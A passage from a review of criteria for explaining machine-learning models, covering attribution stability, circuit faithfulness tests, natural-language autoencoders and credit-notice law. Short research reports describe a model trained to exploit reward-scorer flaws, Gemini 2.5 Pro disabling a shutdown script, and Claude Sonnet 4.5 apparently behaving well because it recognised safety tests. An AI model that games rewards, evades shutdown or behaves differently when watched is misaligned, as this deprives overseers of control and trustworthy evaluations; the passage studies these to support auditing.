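Z = |average difference| / (s / √M)

Here M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference across them. If Z is below 1.96, the two features count as tied. The lender keeps using its original model and uses the other 24 only for explanation. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, finds that changing the seed alone removes most of the problem when the underlying relationship is linear, so the models don't need different settings.

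If A is slightly more important than B, averaging over enough models will reveal it. Getting the order right 95% of the time takes about 2.71·(σ/Δ)² models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, that is about 120, and averages of 25 models still flipped the order 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with averages of 50, but they trained only 50 models in all, so they probably had just one such average to look at. If A and B are exactly equal in importance, no amount of averaging helps. Two sets of 25 models would still disagree about the order half the time, so the report is stable only if it lists A and B as tied.

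The averaged ranking doesn't order the features within each tied group, and the lender has to train 25 models to produce it. Tied features may not matter equally, since 25 models may be too few to separate them. More seriously, the ranking no longer describes any one model.

### The deployed model and its siblings

One could object to counting this last loss, because the lender used only one model to refuse the applicant and an explanation of that refusal should not have to take account of 24 others.

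The objection is right for the applicant's question. Suppose the deployed model reads utilisation only from bureau A, its siblings are as likely to read it from B, and both bureaus have wrongly recorded high utilisation for our applicant. Correcting the record at A would lower the score to 5.5 and get the applicant the loan, while correcting it at B would change nothing. The deployed model's attribution correctly ranks A above B, which is useful here. In the averaged ranking they are tied, so the applicant might go to the wrong bureau.

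Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking, but they describe auditing a single model for hidden discrimination as a coin flip when features are correlated. That description holds for conclusions about the training procedure, but two auditors who apply the same exact method to the same deployed model will get the same answer, and it will be correct about that model.

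Sibling models matter when a conclusion has to hold beyond one model. A medical researcher who reports that perimeter predicts cancer better than area is making a claim about tumours, but training the model with another random seed might have reversed that ranking. A lender that retrains its model every month may refuse the same applicant next time because of the record at bureau B, after the applicant has corrected the one at bureau A. (A later section covers what this means for the reasons that lenders must give.) The theorem doesn't determine which demand to drop. It limits how well one ranking can describe many models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what attributions reveal about a single model.

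For someone debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own values next to the average, with a warning about the unstable pairs. The same combination could help the applicant, who would learn that this model used the figure from bureau A but the next one may use the figure from B, so both records need correcting.

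## Do the same criteria apply to the inner workings of large language models?

Tests that only change inputs and record outputs can't show which calculation a network performs, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside it. The factors in their explanations are internal components or learned concepts instead of input features.

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and, layer by layer, computes lists of numbers called activations for each token. Its components include attention heads, which move information from one token to another. A circuit is a set of components that a researcher claims is responsible for a particular behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept, such as a language or a profession.

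"Utilisation" has a meaning before anyone explains the lender's model, but a component inside a network has no name until a researcher gives it one, and that name may be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model that chooses the masculine Spanish article for "the doctor". Suppose one neuron drives this choice, and every doctor in the data is a man. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would make the model biased, or "male", which would not. Its measured importance is the same in both cases, so only texts about women doctors, or about men in other jobs, can show which it represents. The paper also reports that learned concepts can depend on the data used to find them. One study found a concept for refusing requests in chat data, but the concept did not carry over to web text.

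### Three criteria for circuits

The usual criteria for circuits come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name, a difference that averaged 3.56. Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads that find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and copy the other to the output.

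Let F(C) be the performance when only the components in C are working, M the whole model, and C \ K the circuit C without the components in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs like the whole model.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of components in C, so the circuit and the model still perform alike when both lose the same parts.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so every component matters in some situation.

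Suppose the lender's program computes H·U twice, in components A and B, and adds 4 times the larger result to the score. A third component, N, computes something that does not affect the score. Let F be the number of joint points our applicant receives.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap (low is good) | Largest completeness gap (low is good) | Largest effect of its least useful component (high is good) |
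|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A alone is perfectly faithful because it supplies all 4 points. But with A off, this circuit scores 0 points, while the whole program still gets 4 from B. The minimality test needs the set K for a similar reason. In the second circuit, removing A changes nothing while B is on, so A's contribution shows only when B is off. The third circuit is the whole program, which always passes the first two tests.

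Some attention heads in GPT-2 small are spares, like B. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead. Their circuit includes these spare heads and achieves 87% of the model's performance, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit without the spare heads had a gap of only 0.1, but removing groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. The larger circuit passed that test, but a search for the worst case found a set of heads with a completeness gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire performance.

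This kind of faithfulness test applies the earlier sufficiency test to components. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that this test doesn't show how much the intact model depends on the circuit, and adds a score for the effect of removing the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" in yet another sense, for a similar removal test on which a perfect circuit scores 0.

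Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to make a prediction that could have failed. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead had no such effect. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the result supports both their claim that the heads matter and their description of what the heads do.

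### What it means to switch a component off

To switch a component off, researchers may replace its output with zero, its average output over many texts, or its output on another text, which they call resampling. Choosing the replacement is similar to choosing a reference input for an attribution. The table shows how many of the 4 joint points remain when we switch off both A and B in the lender's program, taking the average over the earlier population.

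| Replacement for A and B | Joint points left |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Average over all applicants | 1 |
| Output for another refused applicant | 4 |

Everyone the lender refuses has both a short history and high utilisation, so the last replacement changes nothing. That kind of replacement is a reasonable way to study how refused applicants differ, but it can't show what they have in common.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the faithfulness of the GPT-2 circuit in several reasonable ways. The score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they replaced whole components or single connections, at which tokens they did so, and what they used as the replacement. Even with a fixed method, the score varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual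 sentences.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the way researchers switch off components partly determines the task. Zeros remove the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the components that compute it. An average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the components that select the right name. Miller and colleagues also show this effect in a tiny model compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs to the correct circuit when researchers use zeros, but not when they use resampling.

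The choice can also change which of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. On a task in which the model must complete a year with a later one, 4.4% of pairs were misranked with resampling and 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the new prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Averages did worse than zeros on some tasks and better on others.

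The test on new prompts also switched off everything outside the circuit, by resampling, so the high figure for zeros may partly reflect a difference between two questions, as Miller and colleagues would expect. But when both scores used resampling, misranking still affected 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs among circuits found by four automatic search methods. The two scores still differed, since one compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens and the other only the answers. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the unusual signals a circuit receives when the rest of the model is off. Restoring some of the normal signals reversed 96 of 100 misrankings they selected for this test.

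Faithfulness scores are still informative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and the real circuit always scored higher. But a faithfulness score is incomplete without a description of the replacement, just as an attribution is incomplete without its reference input.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A circuit or a dictionary of concepts still needs a specialist to interpret it. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation.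 Training reduces the average squared error between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. They report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs this average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Both copies first train on summaries written by another language model, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

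Some descriptions have led researchers to discoveries they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

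The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. They told Claude in a prompt that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. Odd answers became more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the set-up was fragile and hard to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

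In the most demanding test, an AI auditor had to discover the motive behind a model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The model had these habits because researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new tool but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When auditors could search only the early training texts, which described the flaws, the search worked well and the new tool added nothing.

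In the August 2026 test by Karvonen and colleagues, however, such tools did not help predict the effects of editing a prompt.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The descriptions contain many false statements. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Another, about a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved. Statements were more often true if they described the general theme rather than specific details, or if they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

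For example, suppose a verbalizer describes the output of component A in the lender's program as "short history, high utilisation, recently moved house". The reconstructor can recover the correct value, 1, from the first two phrases and ignore the third. The false phrase doesn't affect the score, so training does little to remove it. In the real system, deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual statements were false.

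The two copies could also develop a private code, in which "blue" means 1 and "green" means 0. Some early runs without the practice summaries produced garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. The researchers tested the later systems for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

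A verbalizer could also quote the original text. The reconstructor is built from the model's own early layers, so it could compute much the same activation from the quotation. The description would then be accurate but would explain nothing about what the model did with the text. Verbalizers do quote some text, though their descriptions are too short to repeat a long text in full.

The most serious problem is that the verbalizer is itself a language model, so its descriptions may be guesses. If an activation contains signs of an exam question, the verbalizer might write that the model suspects a test, because that would be plausible. Readers can check a quotation against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to confirm important findings by other methods. They also say that nobody can tell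 which part of an activation led to a statement, and that the descriptions don't reveal the algorithm the model carries out.

### Two accounts of what makes an explanation better

Researchers have published two explanations of how the same small network performs one mathematical task, and the two contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs general reasons for preferring one explanation to another. They first require an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a chain of causes and make testable predictions. Among explanations that meet these conditions, they rank candidates by "explanatory virtues" taken from the philosophy of science. They consider three especially important:

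- Simplicity, which they measure by the number of things the explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to observations made after someone proposed it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small edit to the explanation E improves log P(data | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity.

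The last virtue counts against the sentence about the white jacket. If deleting it shortens the description without making the data less probable, the original description was easy to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar criticism of sparse autoencoders, because some learned concepts improve the reconstruction but hardly affect the model's output. They also criticise circuit research for treating each task separately and seldom deriving general laws. They favour compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a proof that the model achieves at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

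The list explains well why an explanation can fit all the existing data and still be poor. It is less helpful for choosing between an accurate explanation and a simpler one, because it assigns no weights to its criteria. The formulas also require a probability for the data, and an explanation written in English doesn't provide one until someone turns it into definite predictions.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, reduce the choice to two quantities:

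L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

L is a length in bits. The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity. The second is the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's exact behaviour, so a more faithful explanation has a smaller second term. They set a minimum level of faithfulness and choose the shortest explanation that reaches it, rather than minimising the sum. Among the earlier rules for imitating the lender, this method selects the two-condition rule if 90% of decisions must be right, and the four-condition rule if 95% must be.

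On this account, an explanation must describe each part in enough detail to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance, not just match the model's outputs. The formula 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q gives the right score for every applicant, but it does not fully describe a program that computes H·U twice. A natural-language autoencoder meets only a weaker requirement, because it reconstructs an activation for one input, not the function that produced it.

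Gauderis and colleagues also distinguish the length of a description of the parts and their connections from the difficulty of relating those parts to human concepts. Splitting a model into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it reduces the length by more than it increases the difficulty. The length can be calculated, but the difficulty depends on the reader. They hope that the parts found by compression will usually be understandable, but call this a conjecture. People may still misuse parts they understand, as they did with a short formula in the apartment experiments.

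### Usefulness or understanding as the final standard

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes to measure progress by results on concrete tasks, such as extracting a goal that someone has hidden in a model. These tasks stand in for the problems researchers ultimately want to solve.

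The team's best argument for testing on tasks comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, partly to reduce their reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower error showed about their value. The team learned more by testing them on tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on learned concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did help to discover unexpected things inside models. Without such tests, the team thinks it would have struggled to decide whether to continue this work.

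Simple methods can also be enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task first. After they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He mainly argues that knowing the mechanism helps most when outside evidence can't separate two hypotheses. For example, a model might behave well in a safety test because it always behaves well or because it recognises the test, and its answers would be the same either way. Supporters also argue that understanding can have unplanned uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, whose discovery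 led to better designs for other kinds of language model.

The DeepMind team answers Gao's argument with a case in which researchers looked inside a model without needing to understand its whole mechanism. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's safety tests, researchers suspected that it recognised the tests. They subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, and it then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The team also thinks near-complete understanding is a long way off. Gao points to progress on models trained to have few connections, although *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits found in them are still far from fully faithful.

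*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's position, argues that judging interpretability methods by tasks will gradually lead researchers away from understanding models. These methods take more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, it says, and researchers will keep whichever compare best. It adds that natural-language autoencoders fail by both standards, since they can invent thoughts and nobody can trace their statements to a part of the activation. The objection about tracing is fair, but the audit results are evidence against the claim that the autoencoders are useless in practice.

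Usefulness can't replace truth as a criterion for an explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary example, random highlights improved users' decisions without describing the model. A researcher's claim to understand a model isn't enough either, since researchers have given contradictory accounts of the same network. DeepMind's team allows for this by accepting a falsifiable prediction as a suitable task when the goal is understanding. The prediction that GPT-2 would make mistakes when two names were repeated would qualify. The two sides still disagree about how much effort to spend on mechanisms that have no foreseeable use.

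## What does the law require an explanation to say?

Refused applicants usually can't run a lender's model, so what they learn about it depends largely on what the law requires the lender to disclose. US law mainly requires lenders to name the key factors in a decision. EU law requires companies to explain how they used a person's data, which is closer to describing the model's input–output relationship.

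### Principal reasons in the United States

Since Congress amended it in 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this requirement is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant about a refusal. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant about their right to request them within 60 days. The statement of reasons must include the "principal reason(s)", and saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score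 isn't enough.

The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, explains what counts as an adequate reason:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do in place of "too short a period of residence".
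- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender must give the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The example is "age of automobile".

The rule therefore requires an explanation to be faithful and encourages it to be brief, but does not require it to be plausible or to describe how inputs relate to outputs. A notice that lists only "utilisation" can comply. Most readers would guess that lower utilisation is better, but Cheon and colleagues found a loan model for which this was not always true.

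The reasons must also come from the model that refused the applicant. In the earlier example, that model took its utilisation figure only from credit bureau A. The averaged ranking that Caraker and colleagues propose would also give importance to bureau B's figure, which the lender never scored, so the ranking would be an unsafe basis for a notice. Regulation B does not require the lender to warn the applicant that next month's model may use bureau B's figure.

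### Key factors behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit reports and the scores that lenders or credit bureaus calculate from them. Under § 1681m of the U.S. Code, *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, a lender that refuses an applicant partly because of a credit report must disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores and the key factors behind the score. It must also name the bureau that supplied the report and tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute errors. An applicant whose utilisation is wrong in bureau A's records would at least learn which bureau to contact.

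"Key factors" has a narrower meaning in this law than in research on explanations. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines them as the elements that adversely affected a particular person's score, listed in order of importance "based on their effect on the credit score". The list is limited to four factors, but if the number of inquiries is a key factor, it must be included even as a fifth.

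If the small credit model produced such a score, the list would contain all four of our applicant's features. The order would still be uncertain, because the definition doesn't specify how to measure a factor's effect. History and utilisation tie for first when ranked by removal effect, but delinquency comes first and inquiries second when ranked by Shapley value.

The CFPB states that a lender that discloses these key factors must still give the specific principal reasons for the refusal itself, because the decision differs from the score. For example, a lender might refuse someone who defaulted on one of its own earlier loans, whatever score the credit bureau gave them.

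### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when a complex algorithm makes the decision. Another circular covered the proper use of the sample forms for these notices. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Lenders that use complex models must still give accurate reasons, because the circulars explained the duty but did not create it.

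A new rule in April 2026 changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended them. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

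Shanklin and colleagues confirm that this rule left in place both the notice duty and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Notices are mainly a safeguard against that kind of discrimination, and they can't prevent it if a lender can name a harmless factor when the real one was the applicant's race.

### Information about automated decisions in the European Union

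The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to give people, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These are decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, partly because the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force.

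The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough.

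A second Austrian court then had to determine what information the company had to give her. Its expert listed at least four things she should receive: the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

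According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. An algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. According to a commentary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Court also considers a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step insufficient. The company must find a simple way to convey the rationale for the decision or the criteria behind it.

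The Court also said that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This kind of counterfactual explanation would suit our applicant, although the word "could" makes it one acceptable approach and not a general duty. The lender could write that lower utilisation would have reduced the score to 5.5 and led to approval, without having to rank the four features.

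A company can't avoid the duty to explain simply by claiming that its method is secret. The CJEU requires it to give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that national law can't exclude access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, as an Austrian provision had done.

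Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask whoever used the system, such as the lender, for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR right covers decisions made without human involvement, so the new right may matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score.

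Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing other rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. Delaying those rules could also affect when people can rely on Article 86.

The table gives a possible statement to our applicant under each law.

| Law | What the lender must disclose | Possible statement |
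|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | the principal reasons | "Past delinquency; number of recent inquiries." |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | the score, its range and the key factors in order | "Your score was 9.5, on a scale from 0 to 9.5. Key factors: past delinquency, recent inquiries, length of credit history, utilisation." |
| GDPR | which data the lender used, and how | "We added points for a delinquency, for many inquiries, and for a short history combined with high utilisation. With lower utilisation, you would have scored 5.5 and we would have approved you." |
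| AI Act, Article 86 | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | "A model gave you a risk score of 9.5, mainly because of these four marks. Our loan officer refused you because the score was above 6." |

### The Wells Fargo procedure

The first statement in the table leaves out utilisation, even though correcting it alone would get the applicant approved. A lender could produce this statement with a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for credit notices. The procedure groups related features and reports the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured from an approved reference applicant. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, and Shanklin and colleagues use it as their case study.

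Shanklin and colleagues first ask which reference applicant the lender should use. The Wells Fargo researchers discuss several, but their example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues think an approved applicant near the approval line is easier to justify, for three reasons. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused this person instead of approving them. One of the methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. And an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know where they fell short of the standard rather than how they differ from an ideal customer.

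In the small credit model, this choice can reverse the notice. Each row of the table uses a different approved applicant as the reference.

| Marks the reference applicant has | Its score | H | U | D | Q | Two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | delinquency, inquiries |
| Short history, high utilisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | delinquency, inquiries |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | history, utilisation |
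| Delinquency, inquiries, short history | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | utilisation only |

The last two references are as close to the limit of 6 as an approved applicant can get. Notices based on them include utilisation, because people with a delinquency and many inquiries can still get a loan from this lender.

A reference near the line doesn't always solve the problem of joint effects. If the lender refused everyone above 3, an applicant with only a delinquency would be right at the line. With that applicant as the reference, inquiries get 2.5 points and history and utilisation get 2 each. The notice would list inquiries first, even though removing them would lower the score by only 2.5, while correcting utilisation would lower it by 4.

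Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat joint effects. Splitting the 4 points between history and utilisation avoids counting them twice. That supports the Shapley ranking if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference in score. But Regulation B doesn't define the term that way, and a notice doesn't have to report shares. The ranking also works against the purpose of helping applicants find errors. If our applicant's recorded utilisation is wrong, a notice that lists only delinquency and inquiries gives them no reason to check it.

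Ranking by the effect of correcting each factor alone has the opposite weakness. Suppose the lender added the 4 points for a short history or high utilisation, instead of requiring both. Our applicant would still score 9.5, but correcting either factor alone wouldn't change the score. A lender who based the notice on single corrections would treat both as irrelevant, although together they account for 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice gives a reason to question the Shapley ranking but not a rule to replace it.

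This lender could avoid the choice by listing all four factors, since four is within the recommended maximum, but a lender whose model uses dozens of factors can't list them all.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

The law gives lenders considerable freedom in how they select reasons. The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these.

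These methods assume that each factor has its own points, which is not true of history and utilisation in the lender's model, but they work for the linear version, 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q. Suppose the limit is still 6 and the sixteen possible applicants are equally common. The closest approved applicant then scores 5.5, with a delinquency and many inquiries but neither of the other marks. The table shows how many more risk points our applicant has than each comparison group.

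| Comparison group | H | U | D | Q | Two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants closest to the limit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | history, utilisation |
| All applicants | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | delinquency, inquiries |

The two methods given as official examples produce notices with no reason in common, even though this model has no joint effects. Both notices accurately name factors that the lender scored. A lender that would rather not discuss one of these factors could choose the method that leaves it out.

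*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes the general argument that post-hoc explanations don't serve their purpose when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant may. Different explanation methods can give different answers for the same decision, so a provider who is free to choose among them can pick one that is convenient and hard to contest. A ban on false reasons is not enough to prevent this, because the provider doesn't have to lie.

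The argument shows that lenders can choose convenient reasons, but it doesn't establish how often they do. Some may use whatever reasons their software produces. But an applicant who receives a single notice can't tell whether the lender had good grounds for choosing its method.

One remedy is to require lenders to choose the method, the reference and the grouping of features in advance and apply them to every applicant. This would stop lenders from picking a method case by case, but a lender could still choose one that usually hides a factor it doesn't want to disclose. A regulator could limit this by specifying the reference, such as an applicant near the approval threshold. It would then have to withdraw the second official example.

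Lenders could also rerun the model before sending a notice, correcting one factor at a time. In the original credit model, this would show that lower utilisation alone could reverse the decision, and the notice could include it whatever the Shapley values were. But the lender could still choose which counterfactual explanation to give. Either a longer history or lower utilisation would be enough for approval, and a lender that wanted to delay a new application could mention only the history, which takes years to build. Requiring lenders to disclose every factor whose correction alone would lead to approval would prevent this, but they would have nothing to disclose when approval requires a combination of changes.

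None of these remedies lets the applicant confirm that the lender followed the rules. The expert in the Austrian case tried to make this possible by requesting a list of other scores calculated with the same formula. If two people with the same data had different scores, or if the formula didn't reproduce the scores on the list, CK would have evidence that the company's account was wrong. But such a list can expose other customers' personal data and help competitors copy the model. As a compromise, the CJEU's procedure for protected information lets an authority or court examine material that the applicant may not see.

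## How should the criteria be weighed for a particular use?

A lender can usually give several true explanations for refusing a loan. One may be shorter and another better for predicting other decisions, so someone has to decide how much each criterion matters.

### Combining the criteria

A weighted sum reduces all the criteria to one number. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, choose the attribution E that minimises

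λ₁ · L₁(E) + λ₂ · L₂(E) + …

Each loss L measures how badly E does on one criterion, such as faithfulness or stability, and the user sets the weights λ.

The resulting compromise can be wrong for everyone. In the credit model, compare an applicant with no marks and an applicant with only a short history. Let a and b be the attributions of utilisation for these two people. The faithful values are the 0 and 4 from the earlier example, but stability favours similar values because the applicants are similar:

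minimise a² + (b − 4)² + λ(a − b)²

If λ is 0.5, the answer is a = 1 and b = 3, which is false of both applicants.

Weighting the criteria also means comparing quantities that have no common unit. The earlier rules for imitating the lender had zero, two or four conditions and got three, one or none of the sixteen decisions wrong, respectively. With a penalty of 0.05 per condition, the two-condition rule scores best if we measure error as a share of all decisions, but the four-condition rule scores best if we count the wrong decisions. We could adjust the penalty to the new unit, but we would first have to decide how many wrong decisions an extra condition is worth, and we can't settle that by measuring the model.

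Setting a minimum standard on one criterion avoids having to decide how much of it to trade for another. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure of the fewest features needed to keep the expected error below a chosen limit. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) instead require an explanation to satisfy another criterion first, such as stability, and then make it as faithful as they can.

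An explanation can meet a reasonable-looking limit and still be useless. If a rule must match at least 80% of the lender's decisions, the shortest one that qualifies is "approve everyone", which matches 13 of the 16 decisions but is wrong about every applicant the lender refuses.

Users can also avoid both weights and limits by discarding an explanation only when another explanation is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining explanations form the Pareto front, where improving on one criterion means doing worse on another. The table adds a three-condition rule to the earlier ones.

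| Who the rule refuses | Conditions | Wrong decisions | Refusals wrongly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Short history and high utilisation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Short history, high utilisation and a delinquency | 3 | 1 | 0 |
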